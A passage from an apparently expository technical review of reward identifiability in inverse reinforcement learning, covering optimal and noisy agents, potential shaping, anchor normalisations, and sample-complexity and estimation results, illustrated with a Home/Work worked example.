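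The rule would identify the reward only if agents' true reward functions made their mistakes lose as much reward as possible, and optimal behaviour provides no evidence of that. Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They gave it the agent's complete policy and tried 100 random mazes with ten penalty weights each. Even for the best combination of maze and weight, the average error in the worst-estimated square was above 5. Rawat and Rust also report the objection that margin methods require a demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount, although real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal.

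### Every reward with the same optimal actions

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell's inequalities cover only rewards that depend only on the state. Skalse and colleagues solved the problem for rewards that may also depend on the action and the next state. They assume that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action missing from an infinite record of its behaviour must be strictly worse than those that appear. Under this assumption, the policy identifies the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations.

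To construct any such transformation, choose a number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, with no restrictions. It will be the new optimal value function. Then choose a shortfall $c(s,a)$ for each action, which must be zero if the action is optimal and positive if it is not. Finally, set the expected reward of each action to

$$r'(s,a) = \Psi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Psi(s') - c(s,a).$$

If the reward depends on the next state, one can divide this expected value among the possible next states in any way (successor redistribution).

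Adding the discounted future value $\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Psi(s')$ to $r'(s,a)$ gives $\Psi(s) - c(s,a)$. Its maximum over actions is $\Psi(s)$, attained by exactly the original optimal actions. $\Psi$ therefore satisfies the equation that defines the optimal value function for $r'$, and because that equation has only one solution, $\Psi$ is that function. Conversely, any reward with the same optimal actions fits the recipe, with its own optimal value function as $\Psi$. The recipe thus generates exactly the rewards consistent with the record.

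The table applies it to the agent that goes Home and stays there. The first column contains the invented reward of the earlier sections.

| | Invented | Imitator | Commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen value of Home | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Chosen value of Work | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortfall for leaving Home | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortfall for staying at Work | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward:** stay at Home | 1 | 1 | 0 |
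| **Reward:** leave Home | 0 | 0 | −19 |
| **Reward:** stay at Work | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward:** go Home | 0 | 1 | 20 |

For example, the commuter's reward for leaving Home is $0 - 0.9 \times 20 - 1 = -19$. The commuter gets no reward for being at Home, a small one for being at Work, and a large one for the journey back. It stays at Home only because the penalty for the journey out slightly outweighs the discounted rewards that would follow.

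Suppose that half of all attempts to leave Work fail, and that the agent collects the reward for going Home on every attempt. The first two agents still stay at Home. The commuter now leaves for Work, because the penalty for leaving Home is 19 and repeated attempts to return are worth 36.4 in total, or 32.7 discounted to the moment of departure.

If each state has a single optimal action, the recipe has as many free numbers as there are rewards. In this example, two values and two shortfalls determine the four unknown rewards. The observed choices therefore rule out many reward functions but do not fix any of the four rewards, or even any weighted sum of them. Potential shaping accounts for part of this freedom, since it changes the values but not the shortfalls. The rest arises because an optimal agent never takes a suboptimal action, so its choices do not reveal how large the shortfalls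 are.

### When several actions are optimal

An optimal agent reveals an exact equation only when it is indifferent and shows it. Suppose that at Work the agent sometimes stays and sometimes goes Home. Both actions must then be optimal, so the shortfall for staying is zero, and

$$10\,r(\text{Work, stay}) = r(\text{Work, go}) + 9\,r(\text{Home, stay}).$$

The agent's behaviour reveals the same about its reward whether it stays 1% of the time or 99%. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) emphasises that it matters whether an expert ever takes an action, not how often.

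If the same indifferent agent always went Home out of habit, its record would look just like that of an agent that strictly preferred Home. An analyst who allows for this possibility can require only that the shortfalls of unseen actions are not negative. Constant rewards then fit the record again, because they make every shortfall zero. The result of Skalse and colleagues therefore excludes constant rewards only because it assumes that the agent takes all its optimal actions, and an analyst cannot test that assumption from any record of the agent's choices.

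### States the agent never visits

An analyst usually has trajectories rather than a complete policy. An optimal agent may never visit some parts of its environment, whereas a noisy agent eventually tries everything. If our agent starts at Home, its trajectory only shows it staying there.

Skalse and colleagues show that the recipe still describes the compatible rewards, except that the analyst may now choose which actions are optimal in the unvisited states. Rewards there can take almost any value, as long as leaving the observed path does not become attractive. Suppose that staying at Home brings 1 per step and staying at Work would bring 100, making Home worth 10 and Work worth 1,000. The record is consistent with these rewards as long as the reward for leaving Home is below $10 - 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = -890$. It therefore doesn't show whether the agent has no interest in Work or strongly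 wants to be there but dislikes the journey even more.

If the reward depends only on the state, leaving Home brings the same immediate reward as staying, so no penalty for leaving can offset a higher reward at Work. The agent's choice to stay then implies that $R(\text{Home}) \ge R(\text{Work})$, which is all we could learn from its complete policy.

### Estimating the whole set

Some recent work estimates the set of all compatible rewards, called the feasible reward set, and leaves the choice among them for later. Metelli and colleagues describe this set with the recipe above, but allow unseen actions to have a shortfall of zero. Their problems last a fixed number of steps $H$, with rewards that lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step.

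Because the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities, the estimated set differs from the true one. Metelli and colleagues count the estimate as accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ for each state, action and step. They let the analyst sample any action in any state at any step. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, achieving this accuracy with probability at least $1-\delta$ takes, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

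$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

Sampling every combination equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples, and so does doubling the number of states when the $S$ in the bracket dominates. That second $S$ appears because the feasible set contains rewards with very different value functions, so the analyst needs the whole distribution over next states, not just the average of one value function. For the separate task of finding a single suitable reward, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derived a bound of order $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of states. More samples do not reduce the ambiguity in either task.

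Metelli and colleagues also found that under some common restrictions on the reward, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can greatly change the set of compatible rewards. Suppose the observed action leads to state X with probability 0.501 and otherwise to Y, while the rejected action leads to each with probability 0.5. If the reward depends only on the state, X must be at least as good as Y, but an analyst who estimates the first probability as 0.499 will conclude the opposite. If the reward may also depend on the action, a tiny adjustment to the reward compensates for the error. Requiring the observed action to be better by a fixed margin causes a similar problem, since a small error in the probabilities can leave no reward that meets the requirement.

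### Large environments

The number of samples needed grows with the number of states, which makes the method impractical for tasks such as driving. Reinforcement learning researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a few known features. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that this assumption does not help here.

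The proof uses a one-step problem with two actions. One action has the same unknown reward $\theta$ in every state, and the other always has a reward of zero. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so $\theta$ is zero. An analyst who has seen only the first action cannot tell which case holds without checking every state, however few features there are.

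Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test of whether a reward is compatible with the expert's behaviour with a score, the amount by which the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under that reward. Suppose someone chooses a muffin over a cake. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is incompatible with that choice, but the shortfall is only 0.01, compared with 1 if the muffin's reward is 0. In linear problems, the number of samples of the environment needed to estimate this score depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. The score makes the problem tractable, but the answer is still just as ambiguous because a constant reward fits perfectly.

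### Averaging over the set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging the rewards in a feasible set to decide how to act in a new environment. They show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They instead bound the values and the shortfalls so that every deterministic policy gets the same weight.

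After rescaling, the average is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in the states that the expert visits, like the imitator's reward in the table. An analyst can estimate it exactly after seeing each of those states once. If there are ten such states and each appears in at least a tenth of all trajectories, 53 trajectories are enough with 95% probability, provided they are long enough.

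Lazzati and Metelli tested this averaged reward in a simulated grid where the arrow actions had been reversed, so that "right" moved the agent left. Under the resulting policy, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. Averaging cancels the differences between compatible rewards, leaving little more than a copy of the expert's policy.

### Adding imperfect demonstrators

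Other agents with the same reward can shrink the feasible set, even if they perform worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines one optimal agent with several weaker ones, and finds that estimating the resulting set requires more data than with a single expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does without the optimal agent. Each demonstrator has a stated limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible, and the analyst discards every reward under which some demonstrator would exceed its limit. If the limits are correct, the true reward always stays in the set, and each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

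In one experiment, Kim and colleagues hid 20 shortcuts in a grid of 400 squares and told each demonstrator about only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return under the recovered reward. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty, although none of the twenty was close to optimal. With a standard method that fits a single reward to the pooled data, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treats frequent actions as good ones. In a second experiment, they trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using demonstrators that could each operate one of five tools. The model scored the optimal answer above one with about one mistake in 64% of comparisons with one demonstrator, and in 75% with all five.

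The method needs limits that an analyst may not know, in which case Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would recover only the feasible set of rewards that an optimal demonstrator would have given. That set includes constant rewards, so Kim and colleagues still need a rule for choosing one reward. They choose the one under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately weak baseline policy by the most.

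## What more does a noisy agent's behaviour reveal?

An optimal agent's choices do not reveal how far the rejected actions fall short of the best. A noisy agent takes every action sometimes, and the worse an action is, the less often the agent takes it. The frequencies therefore contain the magnitudes that are missing from an optimal agent's record. The action probabilities of an entropy-regularised agent are a softmax of its soft Q-function, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state,

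$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q_\lambda(s,a) - Q_\lambda(s,b).$$

In the Home and Work example, $\lambda$ is 1 and the agent stays at Home four times as often as it leaves, so staying is worth $\log 4 = 1.39$ more than leaving. At Work the agent stays half the time, so the two actions are worth the same. If the agent stayed at Home 99% of the time, staying there would be worth $\log 99 = 4.60$ more than leaving.

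Kang notes that econometricians call this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who built an estimation method on it in 1993.

The information comes from the rarer action, so an analyst needs more observations when the agent is nearly optimal. Estimating the difference of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 600 visits to Home. If the agent left only 1% of the time, the same precision would take about 10,000 visits. If one of two actions is worse by 20 units of $\lambda$, the agent takes it about once in 500 million visits, which in practice can't be distinguished from never taking it.

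### A reward function for every value function

The analyst now knows how the Q-values in each state differ, but each Q-value combines an immediate reward with a discounted future. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much this leaves open. The softmax formula and the definition of the soft value function together give

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q_\lambda(s,a) - V_\lambda(s).$$

Writing the Q-value as the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, and rearranging, gives

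$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V_\lambda(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_\lambda(s').$$

The analyst knows everything on the right-hand side except $V_\lambda$. One might hope that the observed policy restricts $V_\lambda$ too, but it doesn't. Cao and colleagues' theorem is that for any function $v$ on the states there is exactly one reward function,

$$r_v(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

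under which the agent follows the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function.

There cannot be a second such reward, because the previous equation gives the reward as soon as the analyst has the policy and the value function. To check that $r_v$ works, substitute it into the equation that defines the soft value function:

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_v(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')}{\lambda}\Big) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda} = v(s).$$

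The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one, so $v$ satisfies the equation. It is the only solution, because the largest difference between any two solutions is at most $\gamma$ times itself, and therefore zero. With $v$ as the value function, each Q-value is $v(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the softmax of these Q-values is the observed policy.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ in total. That leaves $nk - n(k-1) = n$ free numbers, which are the values $v(s)$. For a robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, the record supplies 300 equations for 400 rewards. With more moves, the record would determine a larger share of the rewards, but 100 numbers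 would still be free. The analyst must determine these some other way, for example by fixing the reward of one action in each state, as econometricians usually do.

The formula has the same structure as the recipe for optimal agents, in which the analyst chose a value for each state and a shortfall for each suboptimal action. Here $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ takes the place of the shortfall, and the analyst can calculate it from the observed behaviour. It is positive even for the best action, because the value of a state includes the bonus for randomness, which no single action earns.

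The agent's behaviour leaves only the values $v$ undetermined, and changing them amounts to potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$. No other change to the reward leaves an entropy-regularised agent's behaviour the same, whereas many do for an optimal agent in a known environment. Econometricians had already reached this conclusion. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential that depends on the state.

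The theorem applies to every policy that gives each action positive probability, including that of someone who decides by rolling dice. Each such policy is optimal for an entropy-regularised agent with some reward function. A perfect fit in one environment is therefore no evidence for the choice model, even with unlimited data.

### Two rewards for the same choices

The simplest choice is $v = 0$ in both states, which makes each reward equal to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call rewards of this kind myopic, because the future is always worth zero and the agent can choose by immediate reward alone. The table compares the myopic reward with the one for $v(\text{Home}) = 10$ and $v(\text{Work}) = 0$, labelled "Deposit":

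| | Myopic | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward:** stay at Home | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| **Reward:** leave Home | −1.61 | 8.39 |
| **Reward:** stay at Work | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| **Reward:** go Home | −0.69 | −9.69 |
| **Q-value:** stay at Home | −0.22 | 9.78 |
| **Q-value:** leave Home | −1.61 | 8.39 |
| **Q-value:** stay at Work | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| **Q-value:** go Home | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Each Q-value in the second column is the reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state. For staying at Home this is $0.78 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.78$, and for leaving it is $8.39 + 0 = 8.39$. The difference is 1.39, as in the first column, so the agent again stays four times as often as it leaves. At Work, going Home has a reward of $-9.69$ and leads to a state with a discounted value of 9, so its Q-value is $-0.69$, the same as for staying. The two reward functions therefore produce the same policy.

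The second reward function works like the first with a refundable deposit added. The agent pays 9 on its way Home, earns interest of 1 for each step it stays there, and gets 10 back when it leaves. Because the interest rate matches the discount factor, the deposit has zero net value however long the agent stays, so it does not affect the agent's choices.

Yet the two reward functions imply opposite reasons for the agent's tendency to stay at Home. Under the myopic reward, the whole 1.39 advantage of staying is immediate. Under the deposit reward, leaving is better by 7.61 immediately, but the agent usually stays because being at Home is worth 9 more from the next step onwards. The record determines only the sum of the immediate and future differences, so any split of that sum fits equally well.

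The division matters once the environment changes. Suppose half of all attempts to leave Home begin to fail, but the agent collects the reward for leaving even when an attempt fails. Under the myopic reward, it still chooses to stay 80% of the time, because both states are still worth zero, so it doesn't matter where an attempt leads. Under the deposit reward, it chooses to stay only 12% of the time, because after a failed attempt the agent now gets the deposit back and is still at Home.

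Some combinations of rewards are nevertheless the same throughout the family. Compare leaving Home and then staying at Work forever with staying at Home forever. The first plan's return, without any bonus for randomness, is lower by

$$10\,r(\text{Home, stay}) - r(\text{Home, leave}) - 9\,r(\text{Work, stay}) = 5.62$$

under both reward functions in the table, and under every other one that fits. Shaping changes the return of every trajectory from a given state by the same amount, so it cancels when two plans start in the same place. The record of an entropy-regularised agent thus fixes the difference in expected return between any two policies from the same starting state.

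### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

So far the reward has depended only on the state and the action. If it may also depend on the next state, the analyst faces a further ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues call it $S'$-redistribution; the term here is successor redistribution. It covers any change to $R(s,a,s')$ that preserves the expected reward

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

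for every state and action.

A raffle illustrates it. An agent can buy a ticket that wins one time in ten, and the next state records whether it has won. Here are three reward functions for buying a ticket:

| | Reward if it wins | Reward if it loses | Expected reward | Expected reward if half of all tickets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys winning | 9 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
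| Enjoys losing | −9 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

The agent decides before the draw, so only the expected reward enters the Q-value of buying a ticket. If the rest of the reward function is the same, all three agents buy equally often. The analyst sees the result of every draw, but not the agent's reward for it. If the organisers changed the odds, the three agents would begin to behave differently from one another.

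Successor redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. In the Home and Work environment, where every action succeeds, these are the only changes it allows. For example, a reward of a million for trying to stay at Home and ending up at Work would still be consistent with the observed behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues show that a policy's Q-function, if the analyst could observe it directly, would identify the reward up to successor redistribution alone. The policy of an entropy-regularised agent adds potential shaping to the ambiguity, because a softmax depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state. If two reward functions produce the same policy, their soft Q-functions must differ by some amount $B(s)$ that is the same for every action. The expected rewards then differ by

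$$B(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,B(s'),$$

which is potential shaping with $\Phi = -B$, averaged over the next state. A policy of this kind therefore identifies the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution, and no other change to the reward leaves it the same.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action removes successor redistribution. Shaping remains possible, because the analyst can replace the term $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ with its average over next states without affecting behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that all $n$ values stay free, even when transitions are random. Skalse and colleagues say that the requirement rules out some shaping transformations, which is true without this averaging because $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ depends on the next state.

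Because a noisy agent explores, an analyst can learn almost as much about its reward function from its trajectories as from its whole policy. Skalse and colleagues find that the only additional ambiguity is in the rewards for transitions that the agent cannot reach from its starting states.

### Boltzmann-rational agents

The probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent are a softmax of the optimal Q-function, so the same log ratios give differences in $Q^*$. The most frequent action in each state must be optimal. The shortfall of any other action is therefore

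$$c(s,a) = \lambda \log \frac{\max_b \pi(b \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

and the analyst can insert these shortfalls into the recipe for optimal agents. If the Home and Work agent were Boltzmann-rational with $\lambda = 1$, leaving Home would have a shortfall of 1.39 and the other three actions would have none. Choosing zero for both values gives a reward of −1.39 for leaving Home and 0 for everything else. Once more the values are free and the shortfalls are not. Skalse and colleagues prove that this policy, too, identifies the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

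The kind of ambiguity is the same for both noisy agents, but different reward functions fit each one. A Boltzmann-rational agent that leaves Home and stays at Work forever loses 1.39 compared with staying at Home. Both actions at Work are optimal, so it loses nothing after the first step. For an entropy-regularised agent, the same plan loses 5.62. This agent receives a bonus of 0.69 at each step for mixing its actions evenly at Work, compared with 0.50 at Home, so the rewards at Work must be lower to offset the difference. If it stayed at Work by a fixed plan, it would receive those lower rewards without the bonus. Since the two losses differ, no reward function fits the record under both models, and an analyst who assumes the wrong kind of noise excludes the true reward function.

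### Continuous states and finite data

These results concern problems with finitely many states and actions, but a car's position and steering angle vary continuously. In May 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the identification theorem for entropy-regularised agents to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Their problems last a fixed number of steps $T$, and the reward may change from step to step. Cao and colleagues had already found that when such problems have finitely many states and actions, the analyst can choose a value for every state at every step before the end.

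In the general version, two reward functions lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes that the agent encounters with probability zero. For example, a driver who can turn the wheel by any angle within a range will choose exactly three degrees with probability zero, so the reward for that angle can be anything. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an equivalent test. Suppose the agent kept its policy but received the difference between the two rewards instead. The two reward functions are indistinguishable exactly when all the actions it takes in a given state would then have the same expected return, apart from events of probability zero.

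With continuous states an analyst cannot estimate a separate reward for each one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore assume, for estimation, that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. Their method picks the weights that minimise a gap. On one side is the highest achievable return plus entropy bonus, and on the other is the average return of the demonstrations. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimated weights from $n$ independent trajectories, and $\theta$ the weights that the method would choose with unlimited data. If the agent really is entropy-regularised with a reward of the assumed form, $\theta$ contains its true weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

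$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_H^2 \;\le\; C\left(\frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\kappa\,n^2}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $B$ limits how large the feature totals along a trajectory can be. For large $n$ the first term dominates, which gives the $1/n$ rate.

The matrix $H$ in the error measure describes the curvature of the fit, or how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from $\theta$, and $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature over all directions. Each direction in the space of weights can be treated as a reward function, under which each action is better or worse than the average for its state by some amount. The curvature in that direction is the mean square of these differences, summed over the steps and divided by $\lambda$. A feature that has the same value at every step makes no action better than another, so its curvature is zero and its weight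 is unidentifiable. Features that hardly distinguish between actions have a small curvature, so the error in their weights can be large even when the $H$-weighted error is small.

The theorem requires bounded features and weights, a positive $\kappa$ and enough trajectories, with the required number growing as $\kappa$ shrinks. If $\kappa$ is zero, the analyst can remove the unidentifiable directions and apply the theorem to the rest. These directions don't depend on the true weights, so the analyst can work them out from the environment and the features before seeing any choices. Unlike earlier results on recovering the weights, the theorem doesn't require the demonstrations to cover all states evenly.

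The same rate applies to predicted behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the distance between the distribution of trajectories under the estimated reward and the agent's own, minus the distance that would remain with unlimited data. Previous bounds on this excess fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trajectories, so cutting them to a tenth took a hundred times as many trajectories. The new bound falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the same reduction takes only ten times as many.

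The number $d_*$, called the effective dimension, equals $\lambda d$ when transitions are deterministic and the agent fits the model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound of order $\lambda d/n$, so no method can improve on the rate in that case by more than a logarithmic factor. When transitions are random, $d_*$ can be larger, because chance adds variation to the feature totals that is unrelated to the agent's choices.

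Maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed actions most probable, might avoid this loss of precision, but it is harder to compute. In a two-state example with random transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find two reward functions that both fit a trajectory better than their average does. A search that improves the fit step by step can therefore stop at a reward function that does not fit best. They leave open whether any method for environments with random transitions is both as precise as possible and practical to compute.

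## Which assumptions pin down the reward within one environment?

A noisy agent's policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, so the analyst in the Home and Work example needs two more equations. Analysts usually get the missing equations by assuming something about the reward. The assumptions below all apply when the agent is entropy-regularised and the analyst knows its environment and discount factor.

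### A known payoff for one action in each state

In each state, econometricians usually fix the payoff of one action, called the anchor action. The standard example is Rust's 1987 model of a manager who decides when to replace a bus engine. As Kang presents it, the payoff of replacing the engine is part of the model's specification, and the analyst infers the payoff of keeping the old one. The anchor action can differ between states, and its payoff need not be zero as long as the analyst knows it.

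Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that one known payoff in each state is enough to recover all the others. Write $a_s$ for the anchor action in state $s$ and $g(s)$ for its payoff. By the softmax formula, the anchor's Q-value is $V_\lambda(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$. It is also the known payoff plus the discounted value of wherever the anchor leads. Equating the two gives an equation in the value function alone:

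$$V_\lambda(s) = g(s) - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V_\lambda(s').$$

This is the equation for the value of taking the anchor action forever while earning $g(s) - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$ at each step, so it has exactly one solution. The logarithmic term corrects for the alternatives to the anchor action. It is large when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, because the alternatives must then be much better. Once the analyst has the value function, the general formula of the previous section gives every reward.

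Suppose the analyst in the Home and Work example assumes that staying has zero reward in both states. The equation for Home is then $V = -\log 0.8 + 0.9V$, so Home has value 2.23. The equation for Work is $V = -\log 0.5 + 0.9V$, so Work has value 6.93. The reward for leaving Home is therefore $\log 0.2 + 2.23 - 0.9 \times 6.93 = -5.62$. If the analyst instead assumes that moving has zero reward, each state's equation contains the other state's value, because moving from one state leads to the other, but the equations are just as easy to solve.

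| | Staying pays zero | Moving pays zero |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Home | 2.23 | 11.75 |
| Value of Work | 6.93 | 11.27 |
| **Reward:** stay at Home | 0 | 0.95 |
| **Reward:** leave Home | −5.62 | 0 |
| **Reward:** stay at Work | 0 | 0.43 |
| **Reward:** go Home | 4.23 | 0 |

Both columns reproduce the record exactly: the agent stays 80% of the time when at Home and 50% of the time when at Work. In the first column, the agent gets zero payoff from staying in either place, strongly dislikes the journey to Work and enjoys the journey back. In the second, the journeys have zero payoff and the agent likes being in both places, Home rather more than Work. The columns differ only in which payoff the analyst set to zero, but a labour economist would draw very different conclusions from them.

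Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are right. The anchor leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as the policy has independent probabilities, so every policy can be fitted under every anchor, and observed choices cannot show that an anchor is wrong. *Identification and Anchors*, a page of econirl's software documentation, therefore advises users to settle this question before they interpret any recovered reward.

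### How far a wrong anchor spreads

If the analyst overstates the anchor's payoff by $e(s)$, the error $\Delta$ in the value function satisfies the same kind of equation:

$$\Delta(s) = e(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_s)\,\Delta(s').$$

The error in the inferred reward for any other action is then $\Delta(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Delta(s')$. An error of the same size in every state only adds a constant to the reward, which is harmless, but an error in one state can be much more harmful. Suppose the true reward is zero for staying at Home and −1 for staying at Work, and the analyst sets both to zero. The inferred value of Work is then 10 too high, because an agent that stays there collects the mistaken reward at every step. As a result, the inferred reward for leaving Home is 9 too low, and the reward for going Home is 10 too high.

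An anchor that ends the process avoids this accumulation. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialised fiction online. A reader can always quit, and Lee and colleagues set the payoff of quitting to zero, both at once and for ever after. The future term in the anchor equation disappears, which leaves

$$V_\lambda(s) = -\lambda \log \pi(\text{quit} \mid s).$$

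With $\lambda = 1$, an episode after which 5% of readers quit has a value of 3.00, and one after which half quit, 0.69. An error of 1 in the total value of quitting changes an episode's value by only 1. Lee and colleagues used the text of the episodes as the state and concluded that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

Quitting is a more believable anchor than staying at Work, because there is an economic reason to think that a reader who stops gets nothing further from the story. But readers who stop also do something else with their time. If the weaker episodes tend to reach readers late at night, when the alternative is sleep, quitting is worth more at those episodes, and an analyst who sets its worth to zero everywhere will wrongly attribute the extra quitting to the writing.

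### Fixing an average

The same reasoning works if the analyst knows only an average of the rewards in each state. Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus prove this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first posted in December 2025. Choose a reference policy $\nu$ and suppose that

$$\sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$$

for a known function $g$. Averaging the general formula for the reward over $\nu$ gives

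$$V_\lambda(s) = g(s) + \sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\Big(-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_\lambda(s')\Big),$$

which again has one solution. An anchor is the case in which $\nu$ always takes the anchor action. If $\nu$ takes all actions equally often and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state must add up to zero. For the Home and Work record, this gives 0.59 for staying at Home and −0.59 for leaving, with 0.10 for staying at Work and −0.10 for going Home. The analyst can also fix the value of the reference policy in each state, which amounts to a particular choice of $g$.

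These are all conventions unless the analyst has evidence for $g$. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one possible source, a second dataset that records outcomes in each state for people with the same rewards and behaviour. The analyst then takes $\nu$ to be the observed policy and $g(s)$ to be the average outcome in state $s$. The outcomes must measure the reward itself, in the same units as $\lambda$. Travellers' satisfaction scores from one to five, for example, would first need converting to those units, and choices alone do not determine the conversion rate.

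### Estimating a normalised reward

With finite data, the analyst has to estimate the policy and the transition probabilities before solving for the value function. Rust's original method, the nested fixed point algorithm, assumes the reward has a known form with a few unknown parameters. An outer loop searches for the parameters that make the observed choices most likely, and an inner loop solves the whole decision problem for each candidate. Hotz and Miller avoided the inner loop by starting from the observed choice frequencies. Their method can solve the anchor equation by simulating, from each state, an agent that always takes the anchor action, and adding up the discounted payoffs and corrections. Kang warns that the simulated agent must not copy the observed agent's choices, because that would solve a different equation.

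More recent methods can use flexible machine learning models for both steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates the policy by training a classifier to predict the action from the state, then solves the normalised value equation with a series of regressions. However, small errors in the policy can become large errors in the reward. For example, after 100 visits to Work, the estimated probability of staying there has a standard error of 0.05, so its logarithm has a standard error of 0.1. If staying is the anchor, the value equation multiplies this error by ten, and the resulting standard error in the reward for leaving Home is at least 0.9.

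Flexible models also bias the estimates computed from them, because they smooth the data. Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of this bias. For each observed step, they compare the agent's action and the next state with what the fitted models predicted, and weight the discrepancies by how strongly the quantity of interest depends on them. They then add the average of these weighted discrepancies to the first estimate, which cancels its leading error.

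Under their conditions, the corrected estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trajectories, and no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The analyst can compute valid confidence intervals for quantities such as the expected return of a new policy under the normalised reward. The conditions require that every action has a probability above some fixed positive level in every state, and that the first-stage estimates improve fast enough as $n$ grows. The intervals account only for sampling error. If the true reward for staying at Work is −1 and the analyst has assumed zero, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

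### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many machine learning researchers assume instead that the reward is a function $R(s)$ of the state. As in Ng and Russell's inequalities, the reward then cancels, and only where two actions lead can explain the agent's preference between them:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big)\,V_\lambda(s').$$

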